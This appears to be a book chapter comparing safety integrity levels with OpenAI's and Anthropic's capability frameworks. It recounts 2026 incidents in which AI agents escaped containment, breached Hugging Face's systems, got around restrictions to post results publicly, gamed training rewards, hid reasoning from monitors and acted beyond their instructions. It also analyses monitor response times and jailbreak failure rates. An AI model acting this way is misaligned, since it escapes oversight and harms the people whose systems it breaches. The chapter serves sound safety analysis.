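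A supervisor also depends heavily on its fallback. When the autoencoder rejected an image, SMIRK did not brake. This guards against needless braking and is reasonable if the car has a driver. A driverless taxi would need a different response, such as slowing down while the radar still detects something in its path.

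## Capability thresholds and staged safeguards for general-purpose AI

SMIRK's safety case could start from one hazard because its network had one task. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft letters, write software and look for security flaws, and its developer does not know which of these a given user will want. Developers therefore grade what a model can do and add safeguards as its capabilities become more dangerous.

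### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade their models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

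| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
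| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 rate of progress |

The two levels differ mainly in when the safeguards have to be ready. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The requirements for High models also depend on the type of capability. High capability in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company, while High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls.

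OpenAI runs automated tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and sometimes asks experts to investigate further. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to draw out more capability.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began with a similar scheme in 2023. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises an early version, which used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 standards applied to Anthropic's models at the time, and capabilities such as help with biological or nuclear weapons triggered the stricter ASL-3 standards for security and deployment.

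Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February, moved the notes on AI Safety Levels to an appendix. The main text now covers a safety roadmap and Risk Reports. According to AiNews, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, the threats and the mitigations. The company also acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, has the same structure.

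The change resembles ISO's decision in ISO/PAS 8800 to replace a fixed table with an argument specific to each product. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises people had relied on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, replies that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Both points seem right, and together they make the role of whoever reviews the reports more important.

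### Comparison with integrity levels

| | Safety integrity level | Capability level |
|---|---|---|
| What the grade describes | The risk reduction that a safety function must deliver | What a model can do before safeguards |
| Tolerable risk | A frequency that the company or regulator chooses | OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure |
| Who checks | An assessor, who must be more independent at higher levels | Mainly the developer, with outside review in some cases |
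| Time limit | The process safety time | None for the level itself, but OpenAI sets one for responses to monitoring alerts |
| Return to normal | Repair or reset under rules written in advance | New safeguards and a decision by the developer |

Process engineers first assess the risk from a vessel without its safety trip, and OpenAI similarly tests a model that rarely refuses. But OpenAI has no tolerable frequency of harm from which to derive how reliable its safeguards must be. Although it sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and assesses the remaining risk, two reviewers could accept very different thresholds for the same capability level. OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels are therefore closer to the severity rating used to determine an ASIL than to an ASIL or a SIL.

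OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, because blocking an attacker achieves less if the attacker can use the other model, but a chemical company could not relax its pressure trip just because a neighbouring plant had none.

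Outside checks on AI developers are weaker than those at the higher SILs. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This is a step towards an assessor whom the project team does not choose.

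### The pauses and access limits of 2026

Both companies had to use staged responses in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's containment failed and agents in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Response | Trigger | Intermediate state | Exit condition |
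|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, by July | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | No access, then limited internal access under monitoring | Tests of new safeguards on earlier failures |
| OpenAI's training pause, announced in August | The Hugging Face incident and signs that a new model might be Critical | A two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and a longer hold on the largest run | Stricter security and monitoring for each type of work |
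| Anthropic's evaluations and training environments, August | Unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations | A pause in cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | New monitoring and isolation, with manual review of some environments |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, September | A Critical rating | Advanced functions for a small group of testers only | Later access for defenders, with no published test for widening it |
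| OpenAI's training pause, September | A research model's unauthorised internet access | An 11-day pause for the most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |

A capability threshold triggered only the limits on Astra and part of the August pause. The other triggers were observed failures, all far below the framework's definition of severe harm. A scheme designed around harms on the scale of thousands of deaths gives little guidance on smaller failures, which are likely to appear first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework.

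Astra also exposed a gap at the top of the scale. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified matching safeguards. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that those safeguards did not yet exist. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet them. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

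Acting on "cannot rule out" was sensible, just as a car should slow down well before its sensors confirm that someone is in the road. OpenAI can also argue that its August controls were the missing specification. But the company designed this stage after reaching it, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging the response.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same restriction on the advanced functions. OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The restriction is a degraded mode for one function, since other users keep the rest of the model. The safeguards can also cause spurious trips. OpenAI warned that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate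 work, including tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

### How quickly the monitors act

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says it is left to staff. By OpenAI's account, the safeguard is like a warning that a driver must act on, rather than a system that stops the car if the driver fails to respond.

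If both steps take their full time, an agent could continue for an hour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model that can work on a problem for days needed about an hour to find a way around its restrictions and post its results on a public website. OpenAI has not published an equivalent of the fault-tolerant time interval, so it is unclear how much harm an agent could do before the deadline.

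Anthropic chose a faster response for its evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only if the classifier detects the attempt, but it does not depend on how quickly someone answers an alert. OpenAI's monitors for the released version of Astra can also stop activity automatically.

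### What allowed work to resume

OpenAI restored limited access to the long-horizon model after replaying a small set of sessions in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after that. The replay was weaker evidence than replaying a recording through a pedestrian detector, because the model did not always attempt the same action again. It also mainly tested failures OpenAI already knew about. Limiting access and using a monitor that could pause a session was a reasonable way to allow for failures it did not know about.

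After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let work resume one type at a time, as each met the new requirements. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who argued that such pauses should last long enough for companies to meet a safety bar rather than for a fixed period. A safety bar is a good exit condition, provided the company sets it before commercial pressure to restart builds up.

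The September condition was vaguer, as OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that, before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from the monitors.

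Finding several unknown flaws gives some reason to expect more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier that year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this by 22 October. A more robust change was to train frontier models without live internet access, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described in November as the responsible approach. Process engineers similarly prefer to remove a hazard where they can, because they then don't need a safety trip to protect against it.

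Anthropic had resumed its cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August. Some high-risk environments stayed out of use pending manual review, and others pending an updated classifier. Anthropic had already found cases in which human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so training on those environments continued. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. In a later follow-up, Anthropic accepted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment of this severity, and added tests aimed at it.

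AI training has one safe state that a chemical plant lacks, which is an earlier saved version of the model. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the environments before continuing. Returning to a saved version removes what the model has learned since, but it cannot undo anything an agent has already done outside the company.

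Sometimes a developer responds by withholding a model entirely. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because it was less honest about its actions and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the September pause and hoped to train further models from the same base.

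### Can a general-purpose model have an integrity level?

A SIL is assigned to a safety function, and deriving one requires a hazardous event, a demand rate and a tolerable frequency, none of which is defined for a model released for almost any purpose. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made this argument in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) and proposed that developers first define an operational design domain for an AI system, as they do for automated cars.

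If a chemical company used a language model to advise operators when the vessel's alarm sounds, an analyst could ask how often the advice leads to the wrong action, and whether a failure probability of 1 in 10 is still justified for the operators' response. The answer would not apply to the same model in a hospital. Calling the model "SIL 1" would repeat the mistake of calling a sensor "SIL 3", with even less basis, because a sensor at least has a defined function.

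This argument rules out assigning an integrity level to the model, but not to a safeguard around it. A safeguard that blocks help with attacks on critical systems acts against a hazardous event, and each serious attempt to get that help is a demand on the safeguard. A developer could therefore set a target for the probability that the safeguard fails. Suppose society tolerates one successful attack of a certain kind every 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

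| Successful attacks a year without the safeguard | Failure probability allowed | Equivalent band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | SIL 4 |

Nobody can estimate the values in the first column to within a factor of ten. OpenAI tracks only risks that are "net new", meaning the harm could not have happened in the same way without frontier AI, so there is no record of past cases to count.

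The demands on a model's safeguards also differ from a rise in pressure because attackers choose them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate would be in the SIL 1 range if treated as a probability of failure on demand. But at that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. This calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, and real attempts are not independent. Even so, an average over test requests is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would withstand an attacker who keeps searching for a request that works.

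These difficulties explain much of the appeal of grading capability. A developer can test what a model can do before release, without guessing how many people will try to misuse it, and can start building safeguards as the model nears a threshold. A capability level is therefore a useful trigger for safeguards, but it is not evidence that they work, and developers still need to state how much residual risk they will accept.

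*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers first set a risk tolerance, then derive from it both the capability scores that call for action and how strong the safeguards must then be. This would apply the logic of a SIL to general-purpose models without assigning a level to the model itself. The numbers would be rough, but a reviewer could challenge a guess of 0.1 attacks a year more easily than a vague term such as "sufficiently".

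### Safety cases and shared limits

Safety cases are another option, and they can combine numbers with other kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and takes "safe enough" to mean that it poses no unacceptable risk. IEC 61508 defines safety in almost the same way, and also leaves open what is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare such proposals with established practice and define a safety case as an argument about a system "in a given context". Having to specify a context raises Khlaaf's problem again, but it is more manageable here because a developer can describe one training run or one internal deployment even if it can't describe every use.

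OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and rely on alignment training (getting a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The proposals include tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that automatically pause a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubting that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

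A safety case that relies on several layers of protection depends on those layers failing independently. Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in 1 of 100 risky situations, and a monitor that reads its reasoning misses 1 attempt in 100. If the failures are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 10,000 risky situations. But if the model hides its reasoning in a tenth of its attempts, and the monitor misses all of those, a harmful action gets through about once in 900. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to conceal what it is doing, but it found that a fraction of its training runs had done this by accident. A single training error could therefore weaken both alignment and monitoring.

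Monitoring is also at the centre of OpenAI's latest proposal. On 30 November it called for industry-wide limits on capability, with developers showing that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity together with other evaluations. For a text of N tokens to which a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N,

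perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one.

Perplexity is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. A shared limit could reduce the commercial penalty for pausing, but only if someone other than the developer can check when a model has reached the limit and whether the safeguards are good enough for development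 to continue.
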